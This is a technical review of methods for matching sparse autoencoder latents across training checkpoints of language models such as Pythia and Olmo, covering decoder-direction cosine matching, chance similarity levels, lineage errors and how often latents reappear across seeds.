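# Following sparse autoencoder features across the training checkpoints of a language model

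## What it means to follow a feature through training

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few simple parts. People can recognise many of these parts, such as one that switches on for apostrophes and another that switches on for legal terms. Researchers mostly apply the technique to finished models, but some now fit sparse autoencoders to copies of a single model from different points in its training to learn when each part appeared, how it changed and whether it later disappeared. *LensLapse* (2026), which presents a browser-based viewer for training histories, says that interpretability tools in general almost always examine finished models, even though factual recall and the specialisation of layers emerge during training.

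Features are hard to compare across checkpoints because training a new autoencoder on each checkpoint produces a new list of features, with no labels linking it to the previous list. A feature with no counterpart on the previous list may be something the model has learned since that checkpoint, or it may be a by-product of fitting the autoencoder again.

### Checkpoints, activations and neurons

Training adjusts a model's weights, its millions or billions of numerical parameters, a little at every step. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one step. When a researcher loads a checkpoint and runs text through it, every layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or a piece of one). Much work on sparse autoencoders concerns the residual stream, the vector passed from layer to layer at each token position. Each layer takes this vector as input and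 adds its output back to it. The vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, two small open models from the research group EleutherAI.

A single neuron (one entry in a layer's list of activations) is often a poor unit to track, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire in several unrelated contexts. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from an explanation called superposition. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If each direction is in use on only a few tokens, the directions seldom interfere, and a model can represent more things than it has dimensions. Each thing is then represented by a direction that involves many neurons. Cunningham and colleagues add that there is little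 reason to expect individual entries in the residual stream to line up with anything meaningful.

The case against neurons is weaker than it was in 2023. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in a model's MLP blocks (the part of each layer that processes every token position separately) are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders provide. Neurons also have an advantage for studying training, since neuron 500 of a given layer is the same neuron at every checkpoint, even if what it responds to changes. However, the finding covers only MLP neurons, so it doesn't provide ready-made units for the residual stream.

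### The sparse autoencoder

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries, and let the autoencoder have $n$ latents, usually many more than $d$. The encoder computes one activation value per latent, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from those values:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(b_{\text{enc}} + W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

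$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and entry $i$ of $b_{\text{enc}}$ determine when latent $i$ fires. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the latent's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to $z_i$. The dictionary is the set of all decoder directions.

Accurate reconstruction alone would not produce meaningful latents, because an autoencoder this wide could copy $x$ with nearly all its latents active at once. Something has to keep most of them at zero. The older method adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of $z$, to the squared error:

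$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The autoencoder could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate, so Cunningham and colleagues hold each direction at length one. The penalty also causes shrinkage, which means that the fitted latents are too small. Suppose one latent with a unit-length direction should take the value $a$. Minimising $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ instead gives $z = a - \lambda/2$.

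TopK, the other common method, keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$$

The loss is then only the reconstruction error, so there is no shrinkage from the penalty, and the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructs better than the ReLU version at equal sparsity, and that the gap widens in larger autoencoders.

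The choice matters more across checkpoints than within one. If the activations double in length between two checkpoints, the squared error grows fourfold and the L1 penalty only twofold, so an unchanged $\lambda$ gives the penalty half as much weight relative to the error, and more latents fire. Two dictionaries trained with identical settings would then differ simply because the activations grew. Gao and colleagues avoid this by rescaling every input to length one. TopK fixes the number of active latents, but it uses the same $k$ for a barely trained model as for a finished one, whether or not their activations are equally complex.

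Gao and colleagues judge a fit by dividing its mean squared error by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average activation. One minus that ratio is the explained variance, which is zero for the baseline and one for a perfect reconstruction. A high value does not guarantee meaningful latents. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly and reveal no structure. A good fit also does not capture the whole model. When they substituted the reconstructions of their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, into GPT-4, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. A feature can therefore be missing from the dictionary even if the model represents it strongly.

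Some latents also stop firing. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures they saw up to 90% of latents die. To reduce this, they set the encoder's starting weights to the transpose of the decoder's and added a second loss term that uses dead latents to model the remaining reconstruction error. Even so, 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead, which is more than a million. A dead latent still has a decoder direction, so someone carelessly comparing two dictionaries can pair it with a live one.

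### Features, latents and their numbering

Researchers use the word "feature" both for a structure in the model and for the learned unit that is meant to describe it. Here, "feature" means the structure and "latent" means the learned unit. Cunningham and colleagues assume that every activation vector is a sparse sum of unknown "ground truth" vectors inside the model, and they hope that the dictionary contains a close copy of each one. Researchers observe only latents, and they have no known set of true features to check them against in a real language model, so they must always infer features from latents.

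Untrained models show how easily that inference goes wrong. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, fitted a dictionary to Pythia-410M at checkpoint 0, before any training, and found latents that each fire for one particular token. The weights at that point are random, so such a latent most likely reflects the identity of the input token as it passes through the network, not anything the model has learned.

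Comparison across checkpoints runs into a more basic obstacle, because a latent's number means nothing. Take a trained dictionary and swap latents 7 and 500: exchange the two rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$, the two entries of $b_{\text{enc}}$ and the two columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Both latents fire exactly as before under their new numbers, and the reconstruction adds up the same terms in a different order. The same holds for any reordering. If $P$ is a permutation matrix, replace the parameters with

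$$W'_{\text{enc}} = P\,W_{\text{enc}}, \qquad b'_{\text{enc}} = P\,b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad W'_{\text{dec}} = W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}$$

ReLU acts on each entry separately, so the new code is $z' = Pz$. Since $P^{\top}P$ is the identity, $W'_{\text{dec}}z' = W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}Pz = W_{\text{dec}}z$, and $\hat{x}$ stays the same. The L1 penalty sums the same values, and TopK selects the same latents, so the loss is the same for both versions.

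A dictionary of 32,768 latents, a size that Gao and colleagues used, has $32{,}768!$ equally good orderings, and training from random starting weights produces one of them by chance. Latent 500 at step 10,000 therefore has no more in common with latent 500 at step 11,000 than with any other latent at that step, unless the researcher does something to connect the two dictionaries. Finding the best reordering does not fully solve this problem, because even two dictionaries of the same checkpoint only partly agree when their random starting weights differ (seed instability).

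### What an unmatched latent can mean

Suppose a dictionary fitted at step 64,000 has a latent for legal terms, but no similar latent appears in the dictionary fitted at step 32,000. There are four possible explanations.

When a latent is in one checkpoint's dictionary but not another's, the model may have gained or lost the feature between them. Xu and colleagues distinguish latents for single tokens from latents for concepts, such as one that fires on both "authentication" and "getRole()". In their dictionaries, the concept latents emerge gradually over training, which makes it hard to say when one "appeared". A weak feature may be missing from the dictionary because it isn't among the $k$ largest latents, or because it doesn't improve reconstruction enough to offset its L1 penalty. A small further increase in its strength can then bring it into the dictionary all at once, even though it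 grew gradually in the model.

A feature that seems new at a later checkpoint may be an earlier one whose direction has changed. Xu and colleagues found that directions keep drifting after a latent's meaning has settled, and that they stabilise fully only late in training. A researcher who compares decoder directions could therefore count one feature as lost and another as gained when the model had kept the same feature throughout.

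The two dictionaries may have divided the same structure differently. In a dictionary for a Pythia model, Cunningham and colleagues found separate apostrophe latents: one that mainly promotes a following "s", one for forms like "we'll" and one for forms like "don't". Another dictionary might cover all three with a single latent. One-to-one pairing would then leave at least two of the three without partners, even though the way the model processes apostrophes had not changed.

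Finally, the fit may have failed, either because the earlier dictionary's candidate latent for legal terms died or because the autoencoder's training stopped too soon. For GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an autoencoder needs to converge grows roughly as $n^{0.6}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. Doubling the latents therefore requires about 50% more tokens, and a wider dictionary trained on the same number of tokens as before will be further from convergence.

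Gain, loss and turning are changes in the model. Redivision and failed fits can arise even between two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint, so they can be measured separately. In real data these causes occur together, and a small change in the model can cause the dictionary to divide features differently.

### Three ways of making the connection

Researchers can train a separate dictionary at each checkpoint and match the latents afterwards, by decoder direction or by firing pattern (a latent's values over a fixed set of text positions). They can also initialize each dictionary with the weights of the previous checkpoint's dictionary, as Xu and colleagues do, so that latent 500 keeps its number. Or they can train one crosscoder on all the checkpoints, with a shared code and a separate decoder direction for each checkpoint; *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does this with 32 checkpoints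 per model.

Training a separate dictionary for each checkpoint lets each fit its own checkpoint freely, but latents can then be linked across checkpoints only by matching them afterward. Warm starts and crosscoders link latents through the training itself, so linked latents share an index, but they risk linking latents that describe different features.

### Models with enough checkpoints

All three approaches need checkpoints, but developers of open-weight models generally publish only the final weights. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) compared the model families of the time by the number of checkpoints available for the model with the fewest in each family. GPT-Neo had 30, BLOOM 8, OPT 2 and GPT-2 only one. Their own Pythia suite has 154 for each of 16 models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. These include the starting weights, steps 1, 2, 4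 and so on up to 512, and every thousandth step up to 143,000. A thousand steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens. Every model was trained on its data in a fixed order that outsiders can reconstruct, so a researcher who finds that a feature appeared between two checkpoints can look up the text used for training between them.

A later extension, PolyPythias, repeats the training with different random seeds. EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1* model card lists 45 additional runs, with nine seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, and again 154 checkpoints per run. Further runs at 160 million parameters vary only the order of the data or only the initial weights. Researchers can use these runs to test whether a feature's history is specific to one training run or recurs in others. The random seed used to train the dictionary is a separate source of variation. Stanford's Mistral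 project also published checkpoints for several GPT-2 runs, and *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses checkpoints from four seeds of the small version, starting with steps 0, 10 and 20.

Newer model families also have public training checkpoints. *OLMo* (2024) reports that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released more than 500 checkpoints with its first models, one every 1,000 steps. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published all the intermediate checkpoints of 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also lists Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models from LLM360, among those with relatively dense checkpoints. *Prelude 9B*, from the European consortium OpenEuroLLM, has a checkpoint every 2,400 iterations, or about 20 billion tokens. Other open releases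 have more widely spaced checkpoints. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from every major training stage, which suit before-and-after comparisons better than a continuous history.

The closest successor to Pythia came out on 30 November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents five models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with a total of 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart. Ai2 argues that Pythia needs replacing because even its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Features that would form only in a more capable model cannot be found in any Pythia checkpoint.

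Pythia still has one clear advantage, which is that it covers the first thousand steps of training better. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses eleven Pythia checkpoints from before step 1,000, but only the starting weights from that period for Olmo 3. Ai2 later produced extra checkpoints for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, but those in its *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* collection are still 1,000 steps apart. Researchers are particularly interested in early training. *Learning to Read Out*, for example, takes 20 of its 32 Pythia checkpoints from before step 10,000. Olmicro also has a different architecture, with 80% of its layers recurrent, so findings about how features develop in Pythia's pure transformers may not carry over to it.

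## Separate dictionaries matched by decoder direction

The most direct way to compare two checkpoints is to train a dictionary on each one independently and then look for pairs of latents with nearly the same decoder direction. Comparing the trained dictionaries requires only their weights, not text. This method works only within a single training run, where neighbouring checkpoints share residual stream coordinates because training changes the weights in small steps. Models that start from different random weights need not represent the same feature in the same direction, so decoder directions cannot be used to match features across the separate runs in PolyPythias.

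### From two dictionaries to a list of pairs

Take dictionary A from an earlier checkpoint and dictionary B from a later one, each with $F$ latents in $d$ dimensions. The researcher first removes dead latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* describes a filter that needs no data: *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a latent as alive only if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine above 0.1. The researcher then scales every remaining decoder direction to length one and computes the cosine similarity of each direction $a_i$ in A with each direction $b_j$ in B:

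$$C_{ij} = a_i \cdot b_j$$

The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two dictionaries of 16,384 latents each give about 268 million cosines, which can be computed with one matrix multiplication. The researcher uses these cosines to pair latents, keeps the pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7, and treats all other latents as unmatched. An unmatched latent in B may represent a feature that the model gained, and an unmatched latent in A may represent one that it lost.

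Some researchers match latents by the absolute value of the cosine, which also pairs latents with opposite directions. The signed cosine is better for following a feature, because a ReLU latent is never negative, so two latents with opposite directions can only push the reconstruction in opposite directions.

The two dictionaries also need similar sparsity and enough training. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched dictionaries from successive layers of Google's Gemma 2 model, which poses the same problem as matching checkpoints. A language model compared descriptions of the matched latents and found almost none with the same meaning in the earliest layers. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to wide variation in the number of active latents between those layers' dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the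 Margin* (2026) reports that the match rate between dictionaries with different seeds rises as they train on more activations. If a researcher stops training one dictionary early, more features will therefore wrongly appear new.

A shared random seed can make dictionaries match better. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report that Google DeepMind used one seed to initialise all the Gemma 2 dictionaries that Balagansky and colleagues matched, and that the good matches probably depend on this. Similarly, if the dictionaries for a series of checkpoints all start from the same weights, some latents may match for that reason, even though no trained weights were carried over from one checkpoint to the next.

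Scaling all decoder directions to length one discards information about how strongly each latent contributes. Balagansky and colleagues keep some of this information by multiplying each direction by the activation level at which its latent switches on, then matching latents to minimise squared distance. For vectors of length one, this is equivalent to maximising cosine similarity, since $\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = 2-2\,a\cdot b$, but using the rescaled lengths produced better matches between layers. The same adjustment might help between checkpoints, where activations can also grow, but it would make a feature that only became stronger look less like its earlier version.

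The threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Bussmann and Leask call this choice somewhat arbitrary in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, but they also tested it. They trained dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 small, then added the larger dictionary's latents to the smaller one, one at a time. Of the 657 latents whose highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary was 0.7 or less, 628 reduced the reconstruction error, so they added information the smaller dictionary lacked. Of the 879 above 0.7, 598 increased the error, mostly because the smaller dictionary already represented what they added. The other 281 reduced the error, so the threshold only roughly separates new content from familiar content.

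### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairing

The simplest pairing rule gives each latent in A its nearest neighbour, the latent in B with the highest cosine. Several latents can then share one partner, and the result depends on the direction of the search. The alternative is to find the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total cosine:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i} C_{i,\pi(i)}$$

The Hungarian algorithm solves this problem exactly. The two rules can disagree even for two latents on each side:

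| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| $a_2$ | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Both $a_1$ and $a_2$ have $b_1$ as their nearest neighbour. The Hungarian algorithm maximizes the total similarity, so it pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, for a total of 0.75 + 0.80 = 1.55. The other matching includes the closest pair in the table, $a_1$ and $b_1$, but its total is 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.20.

One-to-one pairing gives every latent a partner, even if the match is poor, so it still needs a cosine threshold. Pairing the latents separately by encoder and decoder weights and checking that the results agree does not replace the threshold. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that both pairings can select the same partner even when the cosines are only moderate.

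Matching large dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm is also slow, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. EleutherAI reports that a standard implementation took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory for dictionaries of 131,000 latents. Linking dictionaries of that size across all 154 Pythia checkpoints would take 153 runs, or 51 days if they ran one after another.

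For dictionaries of the same model, it makes little difference whether latents are matched one-to-one or each to its nearest neighbour. Paulo and Belrose prefer one-to-one pairing on principle, but found that it paired most latents with their nearest neighbour anyway and hardly changed the share counted as matched. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) compared the 50 most important latents of GPT-2 dictionaries under both rules and found a difference of less than 0.3 percentage points.

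The rules could give more different results across checkpoints, because a later dictionary may split a feature more finely. If one apostrophe latent becomes three, two of them can count as new under one-to-one pairing, whereas a nearest-neighbour search from the later dictionary can match all three to the earlier latent. A count of gained features therefore means little unless the researcher states the pairing rule and the search direction.

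### Why researchers compare decoder weights

A latent adds its decoder direction to the reconstruction. Bussmann and Leask, following the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, argue that the latent's encoder weights have to detect its feature and also avoid responding to other features. The need to avoid other features makes the encoder depend on which other latents are in the dictionary.

Suppose a feature has direction $u$, and a neighbouring feature has direction $v$ with $u \cdot v = 0.5$. To avoid any response to the neighbour, the first feature's encoder vector must be perpendicular to $v$, so it becomes $w = u - 0.5v$. The cosine between $w$ and $u$ is 0.87, which corresponds to an angle of 30 degrees. With two such neighbours, perpendicular to each other, the cosine falls to 0.71. If the model acquires both neighbours between two checkpoints, the encoder vector may turn by 45 degrees,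 almost enough to lose the match, even though the feature's direction has not changed.

Balagansky and colleagues found that matching features between layers by encoder weights alone worked poorly, while decoder weights alone worked about as well as both together. Paulo and Belrose count two latents as a match only if the encoder and decoder pairings agree and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. This reduces false matches, but in a training history it could also reject true ones for the reason just described.

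Decoder weights do not show whether a latent fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes latents that have the right decoder direction but almost never pass the TopK step, because their encoder outputs are rarely among the k largest. Comparing decoder directions would produce a convincing match for such a latent, even though the dictionary hardly ever uses it.

Within one model, features with similar decoder directions usually fire on the same text. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared similarity of direction with similarity of firing for GPT-2 dictionaries and found that the two were closely correlated above a decoder cosine of 0.5 ($R^2 = 0.87$). *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched dictionaries of an image model by each measure and got the same ranking of training methods. These results justify matching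 by direction, which takes less compute, for dictionaries of a single model. They give weaker support for doing so across checkpoints, where a feature can change direction and still fire on the same text.

### How high a cosine chance produces

Each latent's best cosine is the highest of thousands, some of which would be above zero by chance, so a best cosine of 0.3 needs comparing with chance before it is read as partial similarity. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) proves that angles between random directions cluster around 90 degrees as the dimension grows, with an approximately normal distribution. The cosine between two random directions has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for $d = 768$.

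The probability that one such cosine exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. A latent compared with $F$ random directions has $F$ chances, so its best cosine should be near the value of $t$ at which about one success is expected:

$$F\,e^{-dt^2/2} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}$$

For $F = 16{,}384$ and $d = 768$, this gives 0.16. Doubling the dictionary size $F$ raises the result by less than 0.01, while reducing $d$ to 512, as in Pythia-70M, raises it to 0.19. These figures are for the best partner of one latent. The closest pair among all 16,384 random directions would reach about 0.22 according to the limit that Cai and colleagues derive, still far below 0.7.

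Real dictionaries have higher background cosines than random directions do. For example, Bussmann and Leask's larger dictionary has a latent for "make sure" with no counterpart in their smaller one. Its three closest candidates in the smaller dictionary have cosines of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.30, while the formula predicts a best value of 0.13 for 768 random directions. In EleutherAI's dictionaries for Pythia-160M, latents whose encoder and decoder pairings disagreed had an average similarity of 0.33 to their assigned partners, twice the level expected by chance.

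The formula assumes that directions are spread evenly over all dimensions, but activations are not. In the middle layers of ten language models, Delisle and Tan found that 70 to 99.9% of the variance in activations lay along a single direction. If every decoder direction had a cosine of 0.5 with one common direction, two otherwise unrelated latents would have a cosine of 0.25, and the best match among 16,384 latents would have a cosine of about 0.37.

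But that mechanism affects only a small part of the dictionary. Delisle and Tan found that about 1 to 4% of live latents had a squared cosine of 0.01 or more with the dominant direction. For two latents below that level, the direction can add no more than 0.01 to their cosine. The general background probably comes more from models representing related features in related directions. The candidates closest to "make sure" included one for "surely" and "no doubt" and another for "protect" and "security". If 16,384 directions were spread evenly over only 200 dimensions, the best cosine expected by chance would be 0.31, close to the value for the unmatched latents.

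A cosine of 0.3 is not evidence of a match, even though it is well above the theoretical chance level. Cosines between 0.3 and 0.7 are ambiguous. Paulo and Belrose found that most pairs fall outside this range, in one cluster of close matches and another of poor ones. In their example at 0.75, both latents fire on percent signs. In their example at 0.44, one latent fires on abbreviated names in legal citations and the other on punctuation, but they chose their low-cosine examples so that only one latent in each pair had a clear meaning.

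### From pairs to a history

*Sparse Features Through Time* (Inglis, 2024) was an early attempt to match features across training checkpoints. In a four-week project for an AI alignment course, Inglis trained sparse autoencoders on various checkpoints of Pythia-70M and concluded that features could be matched reliably between them. Inglis also concluded that simpler features appear early in training and more complex ones later. This order agrees with the distributional simplicity bias hypothesis, which holds that networks learn simple statistics of their data first.

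The result shows that matching is workable for a small model, but matching features between two dictionaries is easier than tracing a feature's history correctly across many. Researchers usually build that history by linking consecutive checkpoints. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), which also compares firing patterns, defines a lineage as the longest unbroken chain of matches from a feature's first appearance. Two kinds of error build up along such a chain.

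Small turns between checkpoints can add up to a large one. Suppose a latent's direction turns by 10 degrees between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, always in the same plane. Each match between neighbouring checkpoints has a cosine of 0.985, which looks almost perfect. But after seven turns the direction has moved by 70 degrees, and the cosine between the first and last latents is 0.34, about the same as between unrelated latents in a real dictionary. If each turn instead went in an independent random direction, the neighbouring cosines would still be 0.985, but the expected cosine between the first and last latents would be $0.985^7 = 0.90$.

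At the usual cosine threshold of 0.7, two successive matches allow a total turn of up to 91 degrees, so a chain of only three checkpoints can join perpendicular directions.

A lineage can be correct even when the cosine between its endpoints is low. Xu and colleagues found that directions drift during training, so the model may have kept the feature while its direction gradually changed. Alternatively, the chain may have moved from one feature to a related one in steps small enough to pass the threshold. Decoder cosines cannot distinguish these cases. Similarly, Balagansky and colleagues proposed combining successive pairings to link distant layers, but hypothesised that the result would get worse with distance. For checkpoints, a sensible check is to compare the two ends of each lineage directly and, when their cosine is low, inspect the text on which both latents fire.

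The other error is a missed link. If a feature persists throughout training and the method finds its match 90% of the time, the probability of finding all six links is $0.9^6 = 0.53$. Nearly half of these features would seem to disappear at some point, and many would reappear as new ones at the next checkpoint. With 32 checkpoints (31 links), only 4% of the lineages would be complete.

That calculation assumes that failures at different links are independent. If the same 10% of latents failed at every link and the others always matched, 90% of lineages would survive, so the average match rate alone does not determine how many histories are correct. Real failures probably fall between these extremes, since Paulo and Belrose found that rarely firing latents are the least likely to have a counterpart in another dictionary. Complete lineages would then over-represent common features, and rare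 features would seem shorter-lived than they are.

Adding checkpoints reduces how far a feature's direction can turn between consecutive dictionaries, but it does not solve the problem because it also adds links, each of which refitting can break. A researcher can also compare checkpoints two steps apart, so that one poor dictionary does not end every lineage that passes through it.

### Comparing whole populations instead

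Some questions about training can be answered without tracking individual features. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained six separate dictionaries without matching latents between them. Each dictionary came from a different checkpoint of llm-jp-3-1.8B, a model trained mainly on English and Japanese. The checkpoints were at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240. Each dictionary had 32,768 latents, with 32 active at a time, and was trained on the output of the model's twelfth layer on Wikipedia text, half English and half Japanese.

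Inaba and colleagues collected up to 50 of the texts that most strongly activated each latent. They labelled the latent English or Japanese if at least 90% of the text was in that language, and mixed otherwise. They also read the texts for the first 100 latents at each checkpoint and judged whether each latent responded to one token, to a shared meaning or to nothing recognisable.

At the earliest checkpoints most latents were mixed, firing on seemingly random tokens in both languages. The shares of English and Japanese latents grew towards the middle of training. Later the mixed share rose again, but with latents that fired on the same idea in both languages, such as passages that define a term. Latents for single tokens became more common before latents for concepts did, and the uninterpretable share fell throughout. Inaba and colleagues conclude that the model first learns each language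 separately and then the correspondences between them.

Their design avoids both kinds of chain error because calculating a share does not require matching latents at step 10,000 to latents at step 100,000. It may also be less sensitive to the dictionary's random seed. Two dictionaries of the same checkpoint can contain different latents and still have the same share of Japanese ones, but measuring how closely the shares agree would require a second set of dictionaries.

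Comparing these shares can show that the composition of the dictionary changed between stages of training, but not whether a bilingual latent developed from an English one, a Japanese one or neither. The share of English latents could stay constant even if different English latents had replaced all the earlier ones. The shares also count latents, not features, so a later dictionary that splits concepts more finely would have more concept latents even if the model had learned no new concepts.

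The evidence on language is stronger than the evidence on concepts because it covers all 32,768 latents at each checkpoint, not just the first 100. Latents are numbered arbitrarily, so the first 100 are in effect a random sample, but a share of 50% in a sample that small has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The checkpoints are also roughly a factor of ten apart in training steps. That is close enough to put broad stages in order, but each change could have happened anywhere within a wide range of steps.

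## How far two dictionaries of the same model disagree

Two dictionaries fitted to the same checkpoint each contain some latents that have no match in the other. The model is identical, so every mismatch comes from the fitting. Dictionaries fitted to two different checkpoints should therefore have a similar number of unmatched latents, even if the model learned nothing in between. Several groups have measured how much dictionaries of the same finished model disagree when only their random starting weights differ.

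### Two seeds, one model

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the first 8 billion tokens of the model's training data. They used the same text in the same order for all the dictionaries. Under the strict rule described above, which compares encoder vectors as well as decoder directions, two of these dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, the largest model tested, the figure was 30%.

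Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries and found that about 35% of the latents in each had no partner in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of going unmatched in any other dictionary, only about 1% would go unmatched in all eight ($0.58^8 = 0.013$). The disagreement is therefore concentrated in particular latents that repeatedly fail to reappear, while others reappear nearly every time.

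Many of the unmatched latents look meaningful. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict when it fires with 87% accuracy from a one-line description. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary has a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and fires on characters inside longer words. Latents found in more dictionaries scored higher on this prediction test on average, but a clear description does not show that a latent would appear again. If the citation latent appeared at one checkpoint but not at the one before, a researcher could easily mistake it for something the model had just learned.

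The overlap also depends on the dictionary's settings. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell as they added latents or raised $k$, the number of active latents, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, dictionaries with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK dictionaries. They attribute the disagreement to the loss function's many local minima, and suggest that TopK increases it because a TopK dictionary's output jumps whenever one latent displaces another among the $k$ largest.

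### The probability that a latent reappears

A single pair of dictionaries gives only a yes or no for each latent. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the same activations so that they could estimate a probability for each one. They call it the reappearance probability: the chance that an independently trained dictionary contains a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with the original. They take one dictionary as the anchor and compare its latents with the other $N = 95$:

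$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ in the anchor, and $e_j^{(k)}$ is that of latent $j$ in dictionary $k$. The expression in braces counts as 1 if true and 0 otherwise. With 95 comparisons, the standard error of $\hat{p}_i$ is at most about 0.05.

The 96 dictionaries were of the TopK type, with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. Gerasimov and colleagues trained each on a billion tokens of activations from the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, again in a fixed order. The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75. They call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05, and they compared several types of dictionary of the same width:

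| Type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
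| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens instead of the $k$ largest for each token. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$, and JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

The L1 dictionaries have almost no unstable latents, but they reconstruct the activations less well. JumpReLU offers a better trade-off. With 93 active latents, it explains as much variance as TopK with 80 and has about a third as many unstable latents. In the main TopK setting, 38% of latents lie between the two cut-offs, and their average must be about 0.6 for the overall mean to be 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the split when they describe the latents as falling into two groups with relatively few in the middle.

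Widening the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Small differences in these figures deserve little weight, because the unstable and stable shares for the same GPT-2 setting are 8.0% and 44.7% in this comparison but 9.8% and 52.2% in the table.

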